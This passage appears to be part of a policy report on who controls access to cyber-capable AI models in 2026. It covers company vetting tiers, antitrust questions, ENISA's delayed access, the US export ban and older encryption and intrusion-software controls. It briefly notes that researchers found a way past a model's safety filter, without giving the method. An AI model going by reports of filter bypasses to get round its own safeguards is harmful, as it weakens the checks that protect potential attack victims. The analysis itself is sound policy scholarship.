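| How a firm gets approval | A separate application for each service or product, with a target of about a week | An interest form, after which OpenAI contacts firms it considers a good fit |

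Anthropic asks applicants how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and it asks for a company officer to sign off. A member that serves customers without approval can lose all access.

OpenAI publishes less about how it chooses partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* says that submitting interest does not guarantee inclusion or access to a model. It also invites firms to "create differentiated offerings", or products that stand out from the competition. OpenAI is therefore advertising the same commercial edge that the critics say access gives chosen firms.

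In August OpenAI named sixteen partners, including consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, security vendors such as Fortinet and Sophos, and the specialist testing firm SpecterOps. Five of the sixteen were also in Glasswing: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. Large vendors protect many customers, so the overlap does not prove favouritism. But smaller rivals now compete with companies that have privileged access to models from both leading developers.

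Approval is already a selling point. ArmorCode, a security company, publicised its acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in August. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) described this as access to Anthropic's most advanced models, but the program covered only Opus and Sonnet at the time, not Mythos. This suggests that approval can impress people more than it should.

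New testing firms face a circular problem. The easiest proof to offer for Red Team Access is a recent credit in the CVE list, which is presumably easier to earn with that access. A firm without any of the accepted proofs must show recent client work, among other things. These are sensible checks on strangers who want help writing exploits, but they also favour firms that were already in business.

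Independent researchers have felt the competition most directly. Many earn money from bug bounties, which usually go to the first person to report a flaw, so an outsider gets nothing if Apple's staff find it first with Mythos. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code and did not leave the field.

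This is better for the public than for the researchers. Firms outside Glasswing got more attention from skilled people, which partly made up for the firms' lack of access. But Mosk counted reports, not earnings, and these firms may pay smaller bounties or none. Applying for the higher tiers also won't put most researchers back on equal terms, because those tiers are closed to nearly all individuals.

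### Competing with one's own customers

Both companies also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. OpenAI's Codex Security does much the same, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A firm that makes a code scanner may therefore have to ask a competitor for access to the best model.

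On 21 August Anthropic announced that its own scanner, Claude Security, could run on Mythos 5 from that day, while the same model was "coming soon" to partners' tools. In early October Anthropic was still not accepting applications from other firms that wanted to build products on its vetted models. Its scanner therefore had a lead of at least six weeks over any vendor that was not already working with Anthropic on an integration. Anthropic has since opened applications for products whose users cannot instruct the model.

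Six weeks is not long, and there may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic can check its own product faster than another company's. It also applies a similar rule to Claude Security, whose customers see the findings but cannot prompt Mythos. And it earns money from the computing that makers of rival scanners buy, so it has some reason to want them to succeed.

The application itself is more troubling, because a rival has to tell Anthropic what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, and must then let Anthropic retain the data. Few companies would willingly give a competitor that much information. Anthropic needs most of it to detect misuse, but could just as easily use it to decide what Claude Security should do next.

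### What the companies can see

The objection applies beyond scanners. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to keep and review what customers send to certain models and what the models answer, even if a customer's contract otherwise rules out retention. A defender may send the source code of its main product, and the answers may list flaws the defender has not fixed. Google and Microsoft, both Glasswing partners, also compete with Anthropic in AI.

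The terms describe these checks as safety reviews and allow training on customers' data where the customer opts in. They do not specify which employees may carry out the reviews, or whether those employees may include people who work on Claude Security. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has misused anything, but customers have no way to check and have to trust it not to.

Anthropic also learns about flaws from its own scanning. By May, it had reported 530 serious flaws and confirmed another 827 that it had not yet disclosed to the maintainers. It said it was trying to disclose them as quickly as possible, which is believable given the maintainers' backlog. Even so, for some weeks a private company held secret knowledge of flaws in other people's software that many intelligence agencies would want.

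Baloo compares Anthropic with the US government. When the government finds a flaw, officials can put it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the value of keeping it secret against the harm if an adversary found it too. Anthropic has a disclosure policy with deadlines, which is stricter in one respect because the company doesn't keep flaws in order to use them. But Anthropic wrote that policy and can change it.

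Knowledge can also stay within the group of chosen customers. Glasswing partners' agreements originally included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners asked for. In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners they could generally share findings, tools and code with outsiders (The Star, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). Each partner could decide whether to share, so a security vendor could still keep its best techniques to itself.

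### Would competition law help?

A firm that loses business because Anthropic or OpenAI turned it down might think of suing. In the United States it would probably lose.

American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and may even refuse to deal with rivals if they make that decision alone. Hovenkamp, in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, explains the main exception. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the law against monopolies, prohibits a dominant firm from refusing to deal when the refusal serves to monopolise a market by impairing rivals' ability to compete. Typically the firm controls a technology its rivals need, and either won't sell it to them or sells it only on discriminatory terms. A court can then order the firm to deal.

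According to the legal chapter *Refusal to deal*, the claimant must also show that the refusal made no economic sense except as a way to harm competition, and very few refusals meet this standard.

Consider the firm with the rival code scanner. It would have to get through several steps:

- **Monopoly power.** The law firm Farella Braun + Martel puts the usual minimum at 65 percent of the market. In early April a claimant could have argued that nothing else matched Mythos. By the end of the month GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level in British government tests.
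- **Rivalry.** The scanner firm competes with Claude Security, so it could pass this step. A hospital or a university could not, because neither competes with Anthropic.
- **No other good reason.** Anthropic would point to the risk of misuse. It also turns away organisations that it doesn't compete with, and loses revenue by doing so, which makes the explanation credible.

Evidence of motive could change the result. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades, a US Justice Department official, argued that companies quote Trinko, the leading Supreme Court case on refusals to deal with rivals, too selectively. He said a refusal intended to create or maintain a monopoly may still be illegal, and many kinds of evidence can prove it. An email proposing to delay a rival's application until Claude Security had more customers would support such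 a claim.

A company's freedom to refuse customers also depends on making that decision alone. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on a shared list of firms to turn away, they could no longer rely on that freedom, even if their reasons were good.

European law may be more favorable to the scanner firm, though it too applies only to dominant companies. Under the traditional test, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in the Bronner case in 1998, a refusal was unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that wanted access, the thing refused was indispensable to that firm's business, and the refusal had no objective justification.

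In February 2025 the court relaxed this requirement in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make it work with an app for finding electric car chargers. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for other firms as well as itself. Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, thinks the court may have relaxed the requirement too much and too quickly.

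Anthropic sells access to its models so that other firms can build on them, which makes the newer test seem relevant. But the court also accepted that a company may refuse access if granting it would endanger the platform's security. Anthropic is worried about the security of everyone else's systems, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that concern the same way.

Even a successful competition claim would do little for most of those the companies did not select, because competition law protects rivals from exclusion in order to protect markets. A volunteer maintainer or a foreign ministry that Anthropic overlooked would need some other remedy.

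### ENISA and dependence abroad

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months trying to get access to Mythos. Its experience is probably the best-documented example of what depending on an American company involves.

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA to Glasswing as the first EU body (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

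Some reports then counted ENISA as a member before the two sides had agreed on terms. One open question, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. ENISA faced the knowledge problem as a customer, because it might have to let a foreign company see into its systems in order to protect them.

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA was left without access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) concluded that this pattern followed the export rule rather than merit.

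ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It may use the model only for defence. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos 5, did not get the newer version either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

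Anthropic is not to blame for all of this. The US government's order lasted until 30 June, and when it ended, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first. The public record does not show how much of the remaining delay came from the US government, from Anthropic or from ENISA's own demands. The distinction may matter little to the EU, which controlled neither the US government nor Anthropic. The Commission is now working with ENISA on its own plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

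Poorer regions have less bargaining power. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that no African organisation was in the Mythos programme and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change this. Outsiders cannot fully verify the first claim, because Anthropic kept most members' names secret. The second claim was fair when the programme was invitation-only. Since October, African banks and universities have at least been able to apply, but Anthropic has not published how many have done so or what the outcomes were.

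Anthropic is cautious about firms that supply military, intelligence and police customers because, as it explained in October, such firms are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. That is reasonable for a firm that sells phone exploits, but a contractor that only defends a ministry's email also "primarily serves" such customers. The US government was in Glasswing, and government attack teams can apply for Red Team Access in their own name. But if a small country hires contractors for this work, its ability to defend itself may depend partly on an American company's view of them.

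### The companies' replies

The companies can say that access has widened quickly. Anthropic went from an invitation list to open applications in six months, and OpenAI accepted individuals from the start. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) sees an advantage in broader vetted schemes like OpenAI's, because they let more kinds of organisation report on how well the models work.

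This is a strong reply to the charge that the companies reserve access for a chosen few. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so it never defended the short list as permanent. But access has widened mostly at the lower levels. The companies still choose the small group of people who can develop exploits with the best models, and the firms that entered first have had months to improve their products.

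They can also point to what they have given away. Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for each million it wrote. A scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would cost $750, which is negligible for Apple but significant for a volunteer. Anthropic therefore committed up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million in cash. The cash included $2.5 million for two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

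The credits are useful, but a company that pays in its own product spends less than the face value and gains users who grow accustomed to that product. The $100 million also covered all participants, including some of the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic did not specify in its announcement how much would go to those who couldn't otherwise pay. The cash is more clearly a gift, but it is a small fraction of the total.

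The hardest reply for critics to answer is that releasing the models without restrictions would also give power to attackers. Baloo accepts that restrictions can reduce the number of people able to carry out a sophisticated attack, even if they don't stop a determined state. In April, almost none of the flaws that Mythos had found were patched, so giving everyone access to it would have been more likely to harm small hospitals than to help them.

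The need to keep attackers out justifies having a list of approved customers, but it does not explain why Anthropic should keep the list secret, put its own scanner ahead of other firms' or require rivals to describe their products to it. The company could change all three practices without giving attackers access.

### Applicants, refusals and outcomes

Most of this dispute is about facts that only the companies have. For each tier, they could publish how many organisations applied, how many they approved, how many they refused and why, and how long each decision took. They would need to break the figures down by the applicants' country, size and type of work. The companies should also show which applicants sell competing products and which were already large customers.

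Raw approval rates could mislead. If Anthropic approved 80 percent of established testing firms and 30 percent of new ones, it might be favouring incumbents, or the new firms might have worse security. To find out which, someone would have to compare applicants who sent in equally good evidence. The kingmaker charge would have real support if rivals or small customers still did worse, but critics should drop that part of it if they did equally well.

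The queue for access makes the effect of access easier to measure. Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, so some firms get access in November and others with similar qualifications get it in January. Researchers could compare how many flaws the two groups find, how quickly they fix them and how many contracts they win in the meantime. This would be a much fairer test than comparing Cisco with Huawei.

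The relevant record for the knowledge problem is a log of every time an employee opened a customer's data, with the reason and the employee's team. Customers could then see whether anyone who builds Claude Security or Codex Security had read the work of customers who compete with those products.

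## The case for letting governments decide

An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days but has little other recourse. If a US agency issued licences for the same work, a rejected firm could normally ask for reasons, compare them with published criteria and take the agency to court. For people who distrust the companies' power to choose, this is a good reason to let a government decide.

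Someone has to decide whether a filter that wrongly blocks 21 requests for each malicious one it stops is blocking too many, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to impose its answer on people who disagree. A government can also bind every developer, including one that would rather sell to anybody. And its intelligence agencies may know things that the companies don't. Anthropic can watch what attackers do with its own models, but the NSA may know which foreign units are attacking water utilities and whether those units already have a tool as good as Mythos. If they have one, keeping Mythos from the utilities does much less good.

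All this assumes a government that explains its decisions and lets courts review them. In the summer of 2026, the US government made several decisions about who could use the newest models and mostly did not disclose its reasons.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA director would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask for a decision on a model still in development. If the model was covered, the developer could let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

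Under this scheme, officials would have seen Mythos before Apple or CrowdStrike did and would have had a say in whether those companies got it.

Trump also ordered help for organisations that the companies' early schemes had mostly missed. CISA was to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are found and patches distributed. A single company would struggle to organise this for a whole country, so this part of the order supports the case for public authority.

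The rest of the order fits this argument less well. Trump ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Officials need to share test results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that developers would have limited ability to challenge the NSA's decision about a model, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

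### From the ban to the wider releases

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By then, the government had learned of a report that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filter.

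The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had had access to the public model.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a fix without convincing Anthropic that it was needed.

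Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not follow such a process. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier for a power to block releases, with protection against political favouritism. So it would be wrong to attribute Anthropic's complaint to a general dislike of regulation, though a company loses little by supporting a process that does not exist yet.

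On 14 June, 54 security leaders published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the ban and, in future, to assess AI risks through an open, scientific and transparent process. They accepted that the new models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", but argued that defenders would lose the best tools while adversaries kept improving theirs (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). The signatories included the head of the security firm Sophos and the security chief of Zoom. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150 signatories.

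Many of the signatories sell or use AI security tools, so the ban hurt their own work, though that doesn't make them wrong. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the ban had a factual basis. But none of the signatories could know whether the government had secret information as well. Axios mentioned reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

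On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which laws he relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. These are basic questions about any official decision, yet members of Congress still had to ask them six days after the ban began.

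On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the ban in a second letter, which exempted organisations named in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This followed what he called "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

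For a few days, the government allowed some organisations to use the model with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the one with more. This makes some sense because limiting a model to a short list of checked organisations keeps most attackers out, so its filters can be weak. A public model depends much more on its filters, and officials doubted those filters.

OpenAI had announced its own restriction earlier that day. It had planned a broad release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had approved about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which may mean only that officials saw the list. Unless officials can veto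 a customer, OpenAI is still choosing who gets the model.

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." Critics make much the same complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI, and the government did not name the 20 customers either.

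*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter and promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view correctly, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards, even though the ban was supposed to be justified by the safeguards' weakness.

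GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

After the ban ended, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to. When asked whether the export control bureau had analysed the risk itself, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. A scheme is hardly voluntary if companies that stay out of it risk a ban, and Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global (2026)).

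The government and the companies settled the details of the scheme in August. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and the administration did not plan to publish the result. The public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The document was still secret in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Applicants can at least read Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules, although those rules leave a lot out.

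### Could anyone have challenged the ban?

A US agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final choice. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court whether the agency acted reasonably. These requirements come mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the export control statute, as published on GovInfo, exempts most decisions made under it from the Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Lutnick therefore used a power that carries unusually weak duties to consult and explain.

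Someone can still argue in court that an official went beyond the statute or broke the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in a lawsuit on 23 June that an official had gone beyond the statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that argument was serious.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to every foreign national, including people with no tie to those countries or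 to military intelligence.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the rules, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not the model, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can partly copy a model by collecting enough of its answers. According to the Harvard analysis, this argument is weak because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the original code.

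Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government, because an answer that helps someone build a regulated hacking tool might count as controlled technology. But that would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

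Legion sued eleven days into the ban, which ended a week later, so a court had very little time to help anyone. In a separate case, a court temporarily blocked the government from labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The digital rights group EFF said the label would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. So courts can stop the government from punishing a company, at least when the company can afford the lawsuit, but a testing firm that Anthropic rejects has much weaker grounds to sue.

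### Deciding together

Since October, Anthropic has reviewed every new applicant for Specialized Access, its highest tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

Governments could use secret information that companies don't have. Suppose a firm applies to test the control systems of power stations. Its registration is valid, its staff have the right certificates and a client vouches for it. Anthropic would probably be satisfied, but an intelligence agency might know that the owner works for a foreign state.

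The drawback is that this arrangement gives the government influence over access without the duties that are supposed to come with it. A rejected firm may not know who rejected it. Anthropic's October rules did not name the agency involved, explain what officials look for or specify what happens if they and Anthropic disagree. If the firm complained, officials could say that Anthropic makes the decision, and Anthropic could say that it can't discuss what officials told it. A court might also have trouble finding a government decision to review.

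It also applies unevenly, since existing members of Project Glasswing were exempt for current models. Foreign applicants now depend on two American judgements instead of one. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including outside the United States, but a foreign applicant, such as a power company in Portugal, has no say in that decision.

### Controls on encryption in the 1990s

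The US government has tried to control security tools before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Officials worried that exports would stop American spies from reading foreign messages.

Exporters could easily get permission only for weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which a group of computers could search even then. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to find by trial and error. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version.

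By then people outside the United States were writing their own strong encryption software. An Australian programmer, Eric Young, published a free version of the system Netscape used, and American law could not stop foreigners from copying it.

Courts did eventually review the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the licensing rules violated free speech. It withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Court review did put pressure on the government in this case, but it took about five years.

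Jaya Baloo of AISLE told Help Net Security that these restrictions "primarily delayed defenders". That is probably right about businesses and ordinary users abroad, who got weaker products for years. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

But only the intelligence agencies know how many useful messages they read because of the controls, so outsiders can't work out whether the policy was worth it. The comparison with AI models is also imperfect, because anyone who had a copy of Young's program could pass it on. A government could restrict a hosted model like Mythos more effectively, at least until someone releases an equally good model that anyone can download.

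### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

About forty countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each writes its own rules. In December 2013 the members agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software", mainly because firms were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

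The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to take or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. Many proofs of concept do this. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. So a researcher could perhaps send an exploit abroad without a licence but need one to explain how to build it.

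The Commerce Department published a draft of the American rules in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, and the department planned to refuse licences for most products that included previously unknown exploits. Attackers would not apply for licences, but security companies replied that they would need one to discuss a flaw with their own engineers in another country or to report it to a foreign software maker.

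The department received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. The United States then reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software controls to products for commanding and controlling intrusion software. Katie Moussouris, who defended public exploits in the GitHub dispute and criticised the 2026 ban, was one of the experts who helped the US delegation. American rules based on the revised text took effect in 2022.

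Baloo remembers having to explain to officials that researching vulnerabilities is defensive work, and cites the episode as a warning, but it can also support letting governments decide. Officials made a bad rule because they didn't understand how researchers work, but they published it before it applied to anyone, and researchers persuaded them to change it. In June 2026, by contrast, nobody outside the government could comment on Lutnick's letter before it took effect.

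The difficulty is that officials took four years to correct the 2013 text, while GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's within a month of Mythos Preview's launch. A government would need a much faster way to hear objections. By comparison, GitHub replaced its own unpopular draft in under six weeks in 2021.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure for a similar choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its current rules, which the White House published in November 2017, officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's systems.

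Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a hostile army use. It submits the flaw to a secretariat, which it also runs, and the secretariat tells the other participating agencies. They normally have five working days to respond. If they disagree, a board discusses the case. Its members come from the CIA, the NSA and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.

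The board considers how many people depend on the router, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the maker can fix it and customers will install the fix. It weighs these factors against how much intelligence the flaw could provide and whether spies could get that intelligence another way. It also considers the harm to American companies and relations with allies if the secret came out. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency usually tells the maker within seven working days. Otherwise, the board reviews the case about once a year.

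Officials could ask similar questions about a model. How much of the software people depend on could defenders fix with it? How soon will attackers have something as good? Could hospitals install patches fast enough if everyone got the model tomorrow? Baloo recommends the same general approach, in which policymakers weigh the total benefit to defenders against the advantage to attackers instead of asking only whether a tool could help an attacker. A fixed date for reconsidering each restriction would also help, though a year would be far too long for AI models.

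The process has serious weaknesses. Its members are all government agencies, and several want to use the flaws themselves. The rules let agencies keep some flaws out of the process when they have promised a partner secrecy. Outsiders rarely learn how a case was decided. The best-known failure became public only because someone stole an exploit for Windows, widely believed to be the NSA's, and published it in April 2017. A month later it helped the WannaCry attack spread through British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

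The June order may give the NSA a similar conflict of interest. The agency decides which models count as covered, and it also breaks into foreign systems. A model that helps software makers find flaws in their products could lead them to fix ones the NSA is using. There is no public evidence that this conflict has influenced any decision, but because the tests are classified, there would be none even if it had.

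Controlling access to a model is also harder than deciding whether to report a flaw to its maker, which is one decision about one product. Access involves hundreds of applicants, a new version every few months and filters that change between versions. A board of senior officials could set the policy but would need a large staff to apply it.

### Companies and the government compared

The events of 2026 settle some of the comparison between the companies and the US government, but much of it still rests on assumptions.

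| | Anthropic and OpenAI | US government | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can bind only their own customers | Can bind every US developer | Observed as a legal power for laws that Congress passes. Disputed for the June ban |
| Expertise | Built the models and know their filters | Has secret threat information and a small testing office | The companies' knowledge is observed. The value of the secret information is assumed |
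| Speed | Can change a filter or close an account at once | Imposed a ban in a day and took 18 days to lift it | Observed, but for only one ban |
| Reviewability | Few ways to challenge a refusal | Courts and Congress can question decisions | Observed for the supply chain label. Assumed for export bans on models |
| Impartiality | Sell products that compete with some applicants' | Was in a public dispute with the company it banned | The conflicts are observed. Their effect on decisions is assumed |

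The government lacks expertise partly because it has spent little on it. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). CAISI's head resigned after three months (The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Even so, it has completed more than 40 evaluations. The British AI Security Institute has produced some of the best evidence on what these models can do, so a government that pays for expertise can get it.

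More money would not have been enough in June. American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as CEPA points out, and the Commerce Department still banned it within days. What the testers knew either didn't reach the people who made the decision or didn't persuade them.

The speed of the ban has both benefits and risks. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals attack hospitals, people would have been glad that someone could stop it in an afternoon. But Anthropic could have done that too, and did withdraw the model within hours of the letter. A government's speed matters most when a developer refuses to act. Sacks says Anthropic refused, while Anthropic says there was nothing dangerous to fix.

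The government did worst on impartiality. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios reported that Anthropic had asked a researcher to assess the evidence and that officials dismissed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later weakens the theory that the government was targeting only Anthropic, but the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request to OpenAI.

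Rasser thinks that a private complaint to a cabinet secretary from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, set off the ban. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. Critics of government control often warn that companies would get a regulator to serve their interests. Rasser answers that companies can influence the government more easily when no regulator exists and access depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". This is a good argument for the agency Rasser wants Congress to create, but not for the system that existed in June.

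The argument from public authority also doesn't cover everyone the restrictions affect. American voters can punish an administration that keeps a security tool from their hospitals, but patients in Germany can't, and neither could ENISA when the ban cut off its access.

The assumption about secret information is the hardest for outsiders to test, but Congress could test it. The four House members offered Lutnick a classified meeting if he could not answer them in public. Someone with the right clearance could find out what officials knew on 12 June that Anthropic did not, and whether it justified taking both models away from everyone.

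## The case for open access, and whether restriction buys defenders time

Lutnick could take Fable 5 away from everyone within a day because it ran on Anthropic's servers. Neither he nor Anthropic could take away an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. For this reason, some security experts think nobody, whether a company or a government, should choose who gets the best tools. They expect attackers to have equivalents soon and think restrictions mainly slow down defenders.

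### The argument for open access

Bruce Schneier had earlier thought it sensible to let the makers of the most widely used software patch first, but by August 2026 he no longer believed restriction would work. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he calls it futile to limit models to selected users, block certain requests, control exports or pause research. Most such rules apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He puts the American companies' lead at a few months at best.

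Schneier also points out that a model's abilities depend partly on its harness, the software that connects the user to the model and controls what the model does. A cheap open model with a good harness can match a better model with a simple harness, so restricting the best model may achieve less than expected from its test scores. If models keep improving, newer ones will attack software that older ones wrote, so he wants defenders to have the newest.

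In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) compares a model to a hammer, arguing that whether it helps or harms depends more on who uses it than on how it was made. He would still have models refuse clearly criminal requests. He also accuses some companies of stoking fear to win regulation that would hurt their open-weight competitors. That may be true of some, but a danger can be real even if the company warning about it stands to benefit.

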